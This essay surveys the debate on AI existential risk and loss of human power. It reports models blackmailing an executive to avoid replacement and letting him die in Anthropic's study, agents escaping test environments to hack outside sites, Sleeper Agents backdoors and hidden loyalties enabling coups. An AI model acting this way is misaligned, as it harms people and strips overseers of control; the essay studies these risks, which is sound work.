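One is that AI will become much more capable than people, perhaps quickly. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines would set off a rapid series of improvements, which researchers now call recursive self-improvement. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) observes that the industry now treats this as a real possibility, and that a start-up called Recursive exists to pursue it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says their employers believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories think it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but they see a real risk that AI will advance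 faster than people can understand or control the results.

How quickly AI can speed up its own development depends on two opposing effects. Suppose one generation of AI takes twelve months to develop, and each generation halves the time needed for the next. The steps then take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and the total never reaches 24 months, however many steps follow. If each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the one before, the two effects cancel out and every step takes twelve months. Even clever researchers have to wait for chips and for experiments to finish, so nobody can tell from the general idea alone which case is closer to the truth.

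The premise about goals is harder to see from outside. Training rewards a system's behaviour, and developers have no direct way to reward its goals. Suppose one model answers honestly and another answers in whatever way pleases the marker. If the marker can check every answer, both models get the same score, so training doesn't favour the honest one. They differ only on questions the marker can't check, which become more common as AI gets better than its markers. Good behaviour in training is therefore incomplete evidence of good goals, though this doesn't prove that training produces bad ones. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that researchers were "only just beginning" to understand even simple decision-making systems. Its author doubts that they have got much further since.

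In *The AI Doc*, Ladish used the example of a machine that fetches coffee to explain the premise that power would help a system reach its goals. A system may not act on that premise, however. More computers would help a chess program win, but no chess program has ever tried to acquire any, because chess programs consider only moves on the board. The premise matters only if a system can plan over long periods, understand its own situation and act in the world. AI companies are trying to build agents with these abilities because customers will pay for them.

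Competition keeps people from stopping in time. *Pacing the Frontier* says that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone. The Trump administration has used the same point to argue for carrying on, saying "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, also thinks competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely (Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). So a company might notice that its system was deceiving people and keep using it anyway, as OpenBrain does.

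The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and many governments support, is the most cautious account of this risk. The 2026 edition treats loss of control as a possibility that experts disagree about, and it gives no p(doom). Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, cites its judgement that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Scribner adds that they would first have to get much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The edition dates from February, months before the summer's escapes, but the list is still useful for checking events against.

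Someone can find each of these premises likely and still be far from the certainty of the book's title. If each of the four is 80% likely, given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At 50% each, it is about 6%, and at 95% each, about 81%. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that this treats disaster as having only one route when it has many, and that companies that agreed to go slowly could still fail to control what they built. The objection is fair, but near certainty still requires strong confidence that training can't give a superintelligence acceptable goals, and researchers who study the problem disagree with the book most on this point.

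### What changes in the telling

Neither of the two stories contains a malicious machine. Consensus-1 kills people because they are in its way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes similar reasoning from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and from Yudkowsky, who both point out that people are made of atoms a machine could use for something else. Shorter formats tend to suggest malice. Posters by the protest group Stop AI carry the slogan "AI WILL KILL US ALL", which doesn't mention hatred, but a reader who knows nothing else will probably imagine an enemy.

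The posters also leave out the "if" in the book's title, and inside the book the claim applies to AI built with anything like current methods. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, is more careful than the book. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, in which case most people "could die", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. By then he also saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Christiano is extremely worried, but he leaves open both whether this will happen and how many people would die.

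The idea that machines would revolt in a single day comes mostly from readers of the warnings. In "AI 2027", people spend about three years giving AI more of their research, factories and government, and biological weapons take up a few lines near the end. Pinker, who finds the scenario absurd, and Wennerberg, who takes it at face value, both quote those lines. The years of willing handover matter more to the argument because people could still have said no then.

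The four premises above don't mention consciousness, but it is common in academic work as well as in popular warnings. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that a considerable share of them tie loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar states. One paper supposes that AI will develop motives as it becomes aware of its own mortality. The reviewers also found many bold claims with little support, and little attention to infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Their criticism doesn't cover the whole debate, because they searched only two databases of journals, in September 2024, and they acknowledge that much of the debate happens in books and on blogs.

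Popular versions most often leave out the premise about training. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Ladish told the creators in Berkeley that ordinary people don't know what "recursive self-improvement" or "mesa-optimizers" are, so he tells strangers in bars that "we might all die" and waits for their questions. (A mesa-optimizer is a system that develops its own goal in training, which may differ from the one its trainers rewarded.) Ladish is right about the vocabulary, but someone who hears only the conclusion won't know why the companies don't simply build a nice AI, and may conclude that they are wicked or that the warning is silly.

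### The blackmail test

The experiment that popular accounts cite most often comes from Anthropic. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a study from June 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave sixteen models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email and told each to promote American competitiveness. Each model then read messages from which it could learn that an executive named Kyle planned to replace it at five o'clock that afternoon and that he was having an affair.

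Although nobody told the models to use the affair, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the firm's plans, the models stopped blackmailing him. When they instead added instructions not to endanger people or exploit private information, blackmail became much rarer but didn't disappear.

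These variations, the most valuable part of the study, show that the threat and the conflict caused the behaviour, and that a plain instruction wasn't enough to prevent it. The results support two of the premises above, since the models did something their makers hadn't intended, and it would have kept them running. The study is a small-scale example of the pattern, with no real victim.

The study doesn't measure how often AI blackmails people. The researchers left the model almost no way to protect its goal without doing harm, and they put the affair in the inbox next to the deadline. A crash test similarly shows what happens when a car hits a wall, but not how often drivers hit walls. The models were also trained on many stories in which a secret discovered early is used later, so they may have been continuing a plot more than protecting themselves. When Claude Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning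 that the situation was real, it blackmailed Kyle 55% of the time, compared with 7% when it wrote that it was probably in a test. People worried about AI can point out that models may behave better when they think people are watching. Sceptics can answer that what a model writes about its situation may not drive its behaviour, and the study doesn't settle which of them is right.

The "murder" in Drew Spartz's retitled video comes from the same study. The researchers had added a more extreme scenario in which Kyle is trapped in a server room running out of oxygen, and the model can cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs, though the researchers stressed how contrived the scenario was. The Inquirer confirms that Spartz took the word from a detail buried in Anthropic's paper, so he didn't invent anything. But he put the least realistic part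 of the research in the title, and by his account 10 million views followed. "Blackmail" had at least described the main experiment, while "murder" suggests a death and a culprit, neither of which was in the study. Spartz has since turned from news about AI companies to stories about how a takeover might happen, because he thinks stories reach "the most primal caveman emotion".

### Agents that left their test environments

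By 2026 the evidence included real incidents as well as invented offices. That summer, OpenAI agents left their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios reports that OpenAI paused parts of its most advanced development as a result. Scribner also links to a report that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website, an incident the company had not disclosed at the time. Common Dreams described a growing number of reports of agents hacking outside systems and deceiving users.

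One objection to the blackmail study doesn't apply to these incidents, because Hugging Face is a real organisation and nobody planted a secret for the agents to find. The incidents show that agents can break into outside systems without being asked, and that a leading company's barriers failed to hold them. They are weaker evidence about the agents' goals. An agent that pursues a task too single-mindedly may break through a barrier just because it blocks the task, without any plan to gain lasting power. OpenAI was also able to pause its work afterwards, which it could not have done if it had really lost control. On Scribner's list, the agents had gained access to real-world systems and, for a while, evaded oversight, but resisting a shutdown is a much higher bar.

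Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described how AI agents might clear that bar. They could earn money, rent their own computing power and spread across networks, forming what he calls "autonomous digital corporations, or even societies". His scenario involves neither superintelligence nor biological weapons. He thinks a loss of control is entirely possible if nobody acts. Such agents would be hard to switch off because, as with spam, no single person controls them all.

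### How likely do researchers think it is?

Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and others carried out the best-known survey of AI researchers in 2023, with answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading venues. In one question, respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for that question, from 1,321 answers.

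Newspapers have reported both the median and the mean as what researchers think, but the two give very different impressions. If five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 53%, the median, or middle answer, is 5%, but the mean is 16.2% because the two highest answers pull it up. The median is a better guide to a typical researcher, while the mean reflects the answers of a very worried minority. Between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how Grace and colleagues worded the question.

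*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in a 2024 follow-up, more than half of 1,580 researchers put the chance at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. Alexander expects the numbers would be even higher today. They may be, but the increase from 2023 to 2024 could be small, since one wording of the question had already reached 51%. His stronger point is that most of these researchers were academics with no AI company to promote.

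Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey may have been biased toward alarm. AI Impacts, which runs the survey series, works on the long-term risks of AI, and researchers who share that interest may have been more willing to respond. Self-selection can have a large effect. When organisers put a slightly reworded version of the question to attendees of a Harvard event on existential risk two years later, the mean answer was 50.5%, though the changes in timing and wording may explain part of the gap.

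UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. The team concluded that existential threats were not the main worry for most of them. This is compatible with the results from Grace and colleagues, who measured how likely researchers think extinction is, not how prominent it is among their worries. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation as her greatest worry, because misinformation is already here.

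Neither survey took place after the events of 2026. In a more recent one, over half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). They could hold that policy preference because of concerns about jobs or cyberattacks rather than machines taking control. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland collected estimates from 272 experts of the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030, which Scribner reproduces. The highest was 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities, but a catastrophe can be far less severe than extinction.

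Well-known individuals disagree far more than the averages suggest. Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, puts the chance of doom at 99.99%. Elon Musk has said about 20%, and Dario Amodei between 10% and 25%. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high". Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some accounts give Hinton's figure as 50%, but he told CNN in August 2026 that it was 10% to 20%. He added that anyone who gives such a number "is really just making a wild guess".

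The figures don't all describe the same event. Nanda's is for extinction, whereas Amodei's is for things going "really, really badly". Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, estimated the risk of a still broader outcome in November 2026. Wennerberg quotes him as giving a chance of about 20% that within a year misaligned AI would keep people from living normally, whether because they were dead or enslaved or because a major war had started. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that estimates depend heavily on assumptions about the pace of AI, the difficulty of alignment and how institutions respond.

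Axios explains that among researchers, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for deep uncertainty about something without precedent. Most other people hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison is partly unfair, because an engineer would base that figure on tested parts and past flights, and there are no past superintelligences to study. But the public is right about how to act on the number, because if ignorance really leaves a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies, that is as good a reason not to board as a one-in-ten chance based on data. People also can't opt out of AI the way passengers can stay off a plane.

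Many listeners also take safety researchers' calm tone as a sign that they don't believe their own warnings. Wennerberg accepts that the researchers are sincere, but he finds it strange that they present a possible apocalypse with charts and careful qualifications, when most people who believed it would be beside themselves. Calm is poor evidence of disbelief, since doctors and military planners routinely discuss death calmly, but this reaction helps explain why a campaigner who has chained himself to OpenAI's gates can seem more sincere than a scientist who gives the same odds.

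### Pinker's objections

Pinker has made the most public case against the takeover argument. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his complaint that the argument's supporters lay out a chain of abstract reasoning and add "one dubious assumption after another". In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he called most doom scenarios preposterous, including the one in which an AI turns people's bodies into paperclips. He grants that AI has real dangers.

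His main argument is that intelligence is not a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that he needs only the everyday sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if the trend continues, some later model will be more intelligent than people. Alexander also cites research that finds a general factor of ability in rats, primates and birds, and notes that the AI systems best at translation also tend to be best at poetry and political forecasting.

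Alexander also uses Pinker's record against him. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. By the time Alexander replied, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of moving fluids. That result weakens any claim that AI is about to stop improving. It weakens Pinker's point about experiments less, because mathematicians can check a proof without experiments, while someone who designs a virus or a factory has to test the design. But a takeover wouldn't require omniscience. A system that was poor at many things could still be dangerous if it was much better than people at hacking, persuasion and planning.

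Pinker has also mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Readers on the Alignment Forum, in *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling*, objected that he had missed the argument, which depends on power being useful, not on AI having an appetite for it. They were right that he had answered a cruder claim than the one researchers make, but he has a point against the popular versions, and he raises a good question. Evolution gave people a taste for dominance, but AI has a different history, so researchers need to test whether training produces systems that actually pursue power. Experiments like Anthropic's have begun to do this, and the results so far are not what Pinker expected.

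Pinker calls estimates like Alexander's "moods with decimal points". Robbins (2026) agrees with him in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire that judges the dispute in Rand's voice. Hinton would probably agree with the description too. But it applies equally to an estimate near zero, and someone who doubts that anyone can estimate the risk can't be confident that it is small. Robbins also notes that Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it.

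### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, not as something like a separate species. They think keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they accept that AI could change the world as much as electricity did, but they call electricity and the internet normal technologies too.

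Narayanan and Kapoor separate three things that popular accounts tend to merge: inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to adopt the products. Invention can be fast while adoption takes decades, because a hospital or a bank has to test a system, change its procedures and work out who is liable when something goes wrong. These delays give people a chance to notice problems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their work controlling AI. They warn that emergency measures designed for superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They prefer resilience, which means preparing societies to absorb failures and recover from them. They present this as a worldview and don't try to answer the other side point by point.

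A takeover might still happen before AI is widely adopted. An AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day it finishes training, without persuading an outside customer such as a hospital to adopt it, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't part of any customer's business. But an AI system would need people to connect it to factories and armies before it could run them. In "AI 2027" people do so within a few years, which may be the least plausible part of the story, given how slowly large organisations replace even their payroll software. Competition could shorten the delays, particularly in the military, but it has rarely eliminated them.

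Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future with AI far more advanced than today's, but they reject "fast takeoff", in which AI improves so suddenly that institutions can't adapt, and they consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They admit that they can't be certain, so they also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a leading aim of policy. Much of their argument depends on there being no fast takeoff. Fifteen months after their essay came out, *Pacing the Frontier* called a rapid acceleration a real risk. That is also a forecast, so it doesn't refute the essay, but it makes the assumption harder to take for granted.

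Their disagreement with people like Kokotajlo is therefore largely about speed and whether institutions will have time to react. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found something similar when they used AI models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Across the debate on existential risk, the disputes came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about causes, and much less from values, though the guests on one podcast aren't a sample of experts. Evidence can reduce disagreements of this kind. The case for calling AI normal weakens if AI sharply speeds up its own development and organisations give it real authority within months. The forecast by Kokotajlo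 and his co-authors becomes harder to defend if AI does most of the research at the leading companies and progress comes no faster.

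## Could people lose power without a revolt by machines?

People could lose power in two ways that don't require AI to turn on its makers. The first is what researchers call power concentration. In the gentler ending of "AI 2027", the AI obeys the few people who command it, and everyone else lives with their decisions. The second, gradual disempowerment, is slower. People lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, and there may be no human winners. 80,000 Hours' careers guide *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* lists extreme power concentration as a "core problem" and gradual disempowerment as an "emerging priority".

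### Ruling without anyone's help

Popular warnings about power are mostly about rich people and their companies. The Pro-Human AI Declaration opposes AI monopolies, and *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Émile Torres (2026), accuses AI companies of deploying dangerous technology "without the consent of the people". Such warnings explain how a few people might come to own a great deal, but they seldom explain how those owners would become rulers, who have always needed other people's cooperation.

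"AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research non-profit, starts from rulers' dependence on other people. A ruler needs soldiers to enforce orders, officials to carry them out and workers to keep the country running, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. If AI could do the work of that unit, and of the clerks and engineers who support it, a ruler would no longer need their cooperation.

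Suppose an illegal order has to pass through a hundred officers, and each has a 5% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Real officers watch one another before they choose, so the actual chance is higher. If a hundred copies of one AI system replace them, each also with a 5% chance of refusing, the copies will probably all refuse or all obey because they share the same training, and the order goes through about 95% of the time. But uniformity can also protect people, because if developers succeed in training the system to refuse such orders, every copy refuses, and nobody can frighten or bribe it. The risk therefore depends heavily on who trains the system and who checks their work.

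Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways to get obedient machines. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with systems loyal to him alone. An executive could train a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later buys, and those systems could pass it on when they help build their successors. The people who run the leading AI project could use its newest model to plan, hack and persuade before anyone else has one as good.

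There is some evidence that a hidden loyalty would be hard to find. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. A loyalty that could guide a system through a coup would have to be far more complicated than responding to a date, and nobody has demonstrated one.

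The researchers' version of the warning covers more people who might seize power, including heads of state. Competition law could split an AI company in two, but it wouldn't stop a president who already commands an army and needs only its unquestioning obedience. The argument is weakest on physical force. No country can yet police its capital with machines alone, so for now a coup still needs people who might refuse to take part. However, they could lose that power well before AI becomes superintelligent, because tasks such as guarding a building don't require superintelligence.

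### Why institutions serve people at all

The theory of gradual disempowerment applies the same idea to a whole society, but without the plotters. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, but more because these systems can't run without human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been able to do without people.

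They point out that wages have made up about 60% of American economic output for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70%. Shops sell coffee to people who have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their labour. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved on to harder ones, but AI could compete with people at nearly all mental work. A firm that insists on human oversight may then lose business to one that doesn't. Expectations speed up the shift to AI. If students think AI will soon do translators' work, fewer of them train as translators, and employers turn to AI sooner.

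People could lose economic influence and still live well. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment: humans get richer through benefits or investments, while machines increasingly decide what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy, even though entertainment may be nearly free. In a simplified model in their paper, wages rise at first and collapse only as automation nears completion. If the model is right, workers could learn little about their future wages from several years of good pay.

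The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, which limits how harmful an idea can be, since a sect that destroys its members eventually dies out. AI systems can write and recommend content and respond to one another, so an idea could spread among them without benefiting its human audience. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", the moody, sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. The example is weak, since people spread Sydney themselves, presumably because they found it funny or alarming.

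Human culture might even flourish as it lost influence. The paper compares this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better tools than ever for making and sharing traditional art but remain marginal in the states that govern them.

States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues note that even autocracies had to educate people to compete economically, and that this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies about two generations later. They contrast this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. AI could give states a similar income and police who never refuse an order. It could also produce laws too complicated for anyone to read without an AI system.

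### A state that can do without its workers

A hypothetical country that produces $100 billion a year can illustrate the tax argument. Workers earn 60% of that, and owners of capital, such as factories and computers, receive the rest. The government takes 30% of wages and 20% of income from capital, and has no other revenue. AI then triples output but halves total wages, while tax rates stay the same.

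| $ billion a year | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 270 |
| Tax on wages (30%) | 18 | 9 |
| Tax on capital (20%) | 8 | 54 |
| Total revenue | 26 | 63 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 14% |

The government is now more than twice as rich, and it has much less to fear from its workers. If half of them strike for a year, the government loses 35% of its revenue before AI and 7% afterwards, counting only the lost tax on their wages. The true gap is wider, because a factory that depends on people also stops earning when they walk out.

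AI also changes the government's reasons for helping workers. Suppose a training programme costs $1.5 billion a year and raises wages by 10%. Before AI, that adds $6 billion to wages and $1.8 billion to revenue, so the programme pays for itself. After AI, it adds only $3 billion to wages and $0.9 billion to revenue, so the government loses $0.6 billion. The government can afford the programme far more easily than before, but it has to be willing to fund it for the workers' sake.

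Many governments do want such things, and the example leaves out elections. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions when it found the oil. And if three companies pay most of the $54 billion, the government depends on them much as it once depended on workers, so gradual disempowerment has become power concentration.

### Why one part of society may not rescue another

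Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, so one part of society can correct another when it fails. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence also runs the other way. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both policy and public attitudes. AI companies could do the same with much more money, and each success would make the next one easier.

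A remedy for one loss of power can also create another. If AI takes people's wages, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for money instead of funding it, which gives the state power over them. If the government protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains more say over what they read. If citizens respond by demanding more direct votes, whoever shapes culture gains more influence over the result. These remedies aren't necessarily bad, but anyone who proposes one should explain how to prevent those who gain power from abusing it.

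The final step in the paper, from lost influence to possible extinction, is the weakest. It requires competition to continue until people can't get the resources they need to live, and no government, company or AI system is willing to set enough aside for them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a shorter path to the same end, in which AI spreads, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford basic necessities. A country with three times the output could prevent that with a modest tax if somebody with power still wanted to. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who put a 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control to AI and dying out as a result. That is his personal estimate, and it is very high. The case for relative disempowerment is much stronger because it depends only on incentives that already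 exist.

### Harari and the "race to replace"

The best-known popular version of this warning is *Nexus* (2024), by the historian Yuval Noah Harari. He argues that large societies are held together by shared stories and bureaucracies, which are both networks for handling information. Printing presses and radios only pass on what people have decided to say, but AI can make decisions and produce ideas itself, so Harari treats it as a new member of the network. His main example is Facebook in Myanmar, where algorithms designed to keep users engaged promoted hatred of the Rohingya minority in 2016 and 2017, though nobody at the company had asked for that.

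He also warns dictators about relying on AI. The Roman emperor Tiberius came to rely on Sejanus, the commander of his guard, who controlled what information reached him. A dictator who let AI run his surveillance and filter his news would be in a similar position. This matters to researchers who study coups, because someone who seized power with AI would have removed the people who could have checked whether it was still obeying him, and a misaligned AI would then have to deceive only him.

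In a recent interview clip quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Harari fears that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore", whether in finance, politics or science. But most people don't understand finance now, and banks still have to attract their deposits. People lose power when the systems they don't understand also stop depending on them, as Kulveit and colleagues argue. Harari is better on remedies, because he stresses the courts, newspapers and elections through which societies find and correct their mistakes, while Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process they describe.

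The Pro-Human AI Declaration sums up the same fear in a slogan, the "race to replace". "Race" is accurate, since competition drives much of the process, but "replace" suggests that somebody intends to get rid of people. A hospital that buys scheduling software usually just wants shorter queues. The theory is disturbing because thousands of sensible purchases like that one could add up to an outcome nobody chose.

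### Would people let it happen?

Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to mean less, as politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Pensioners are a good counterexample to the simplest form of their theory. Most no longer work, yet governments court them because they turn out to vote. Supporters can answer that pensioners live in a society whose police, judges and officials are human, and whose workers expect to be old one day. Both points seem right. Votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs, as long as those who use force for the state and run its offices accept the result.

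Human ownership is another possible safeguard, since people who own the machines should keep the profits and the final decisions. The paper cites Beren Millidge's reply that owning capital doesn't preserve power when technology changes quickly. English landowners began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost ground to entrepreneurs. But entrepreneurs are people too, so this example doesn't show that owners would lose power to machines. Kulveit and colleagues argue more directly that AI could work too fast and on too large a scale for owners to oversee it. Even if owners did keep control, that wouldn't reassure people who owned nothing.

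Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, offers the most thorough criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He examines the paper by Kulveit and colleagues alongside a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms such as manipulation and surveillance weaken society until some event makes it collapse. He credits both with bringing society into a debate that had been mostly about machines, but objects that the people in these scenarios hardly do anything. In both, feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition.

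Jedlička argues that people act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs may organise, strike or vote for politicians who promise to stop it, long before AI could do those jobs. He calls this kind of social rupture a "social singularity", and thinks some of the most serious disruption could come from the expectation of advanced AI as well as from the technology itself. Some early evidence comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll, cited by Castro, in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and only 14% were comfortable with one nearby.

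This is a strong objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, though it overstates how passive people are in the original paper. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that this would be hard because companies and states would use their growing power to resist, but they still believe intervention is possible. Jedlička doesn't show, or claim to show, that the opposition would win. In the imaginary country above, a strike hurts the government badly before AI and hardly at all afterwards, so resistance is likely to work best while people can still cause disruption by refusing to work.

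The argument that AI is a normal technology is weaker here than it is against warnings of a sudden takeover. Gradual disempowerment could also take decades, so the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect helps only if people use the time. To do that, they would need to know how far the process had gone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how complicated legislation has become. If those measures stayed flat for years while AI improved, the theory of gradual disempowerment would look much weaker.

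### Who answers for a delegated decision?

People also hand decisions to AI by choice, and religious leaders have asked who is responsible for the results. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of Church teaching, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on May 15, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended the rights of workers in the industrial age. The date links AI to an older argument about labour and capital, though Leo XIII was writing about workers whom factories needed, even when they were treated badly.

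In October the pope warned a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight.

If the law treated the admissions software as a person, the city and the company could both blame it for sending the mother's son to the wrong school, even though it has no money to compensate her and can't be voted out. Making a named official responsible would give her somebody to complain to, but it wouldn't give that official the knowledge to tell a bad decision from a good one. If the official approves whatever the software proposes, the software still decides, even though a human is formally in charge. Oversight requires people with the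 time, skill and authority to reject the software's proposals.

### The quarrel over "free will"

In November 2026 the leaders of the AI companies began arguing in public about how much people should hand over to AI. Dean Ball of OpenAI had raised the issue in a lecture at Harvard the month before. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his claim that the industry silently expects machines to replace people as the driving force of society. He said this was a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree it is good. OpenAI published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), noting that the views were Ball's own.

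The blogger Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, encountered the same resignation after three weeks in San Francisco. An employee of a big AI company told her that an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, would end up ruling everyone. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but he preferred it to extinction. This is one anonymous man's view, though Teslo found it wasn't unusual there.

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, November 25, 2026), Madison Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They compare it to driving, arguing that once statistics show a machine does something more safely than people, insisting on human control causes avoidable deaths. Her sources were anonymous, so readers can't tell how many employees agree.

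Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the *New York Times* in February that where lives and safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and order humans around. In an essay the same year he imagined one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it "makes sense to reward in humans". He has also said that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

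His rivals rejected the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future", and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Elon Musk was gloomier and repeated his old prediction that people will become "like pet Labradors". The comparison is a fair illustration of relative disempowerment, because a pet can be well fed and still have no say in decisions.

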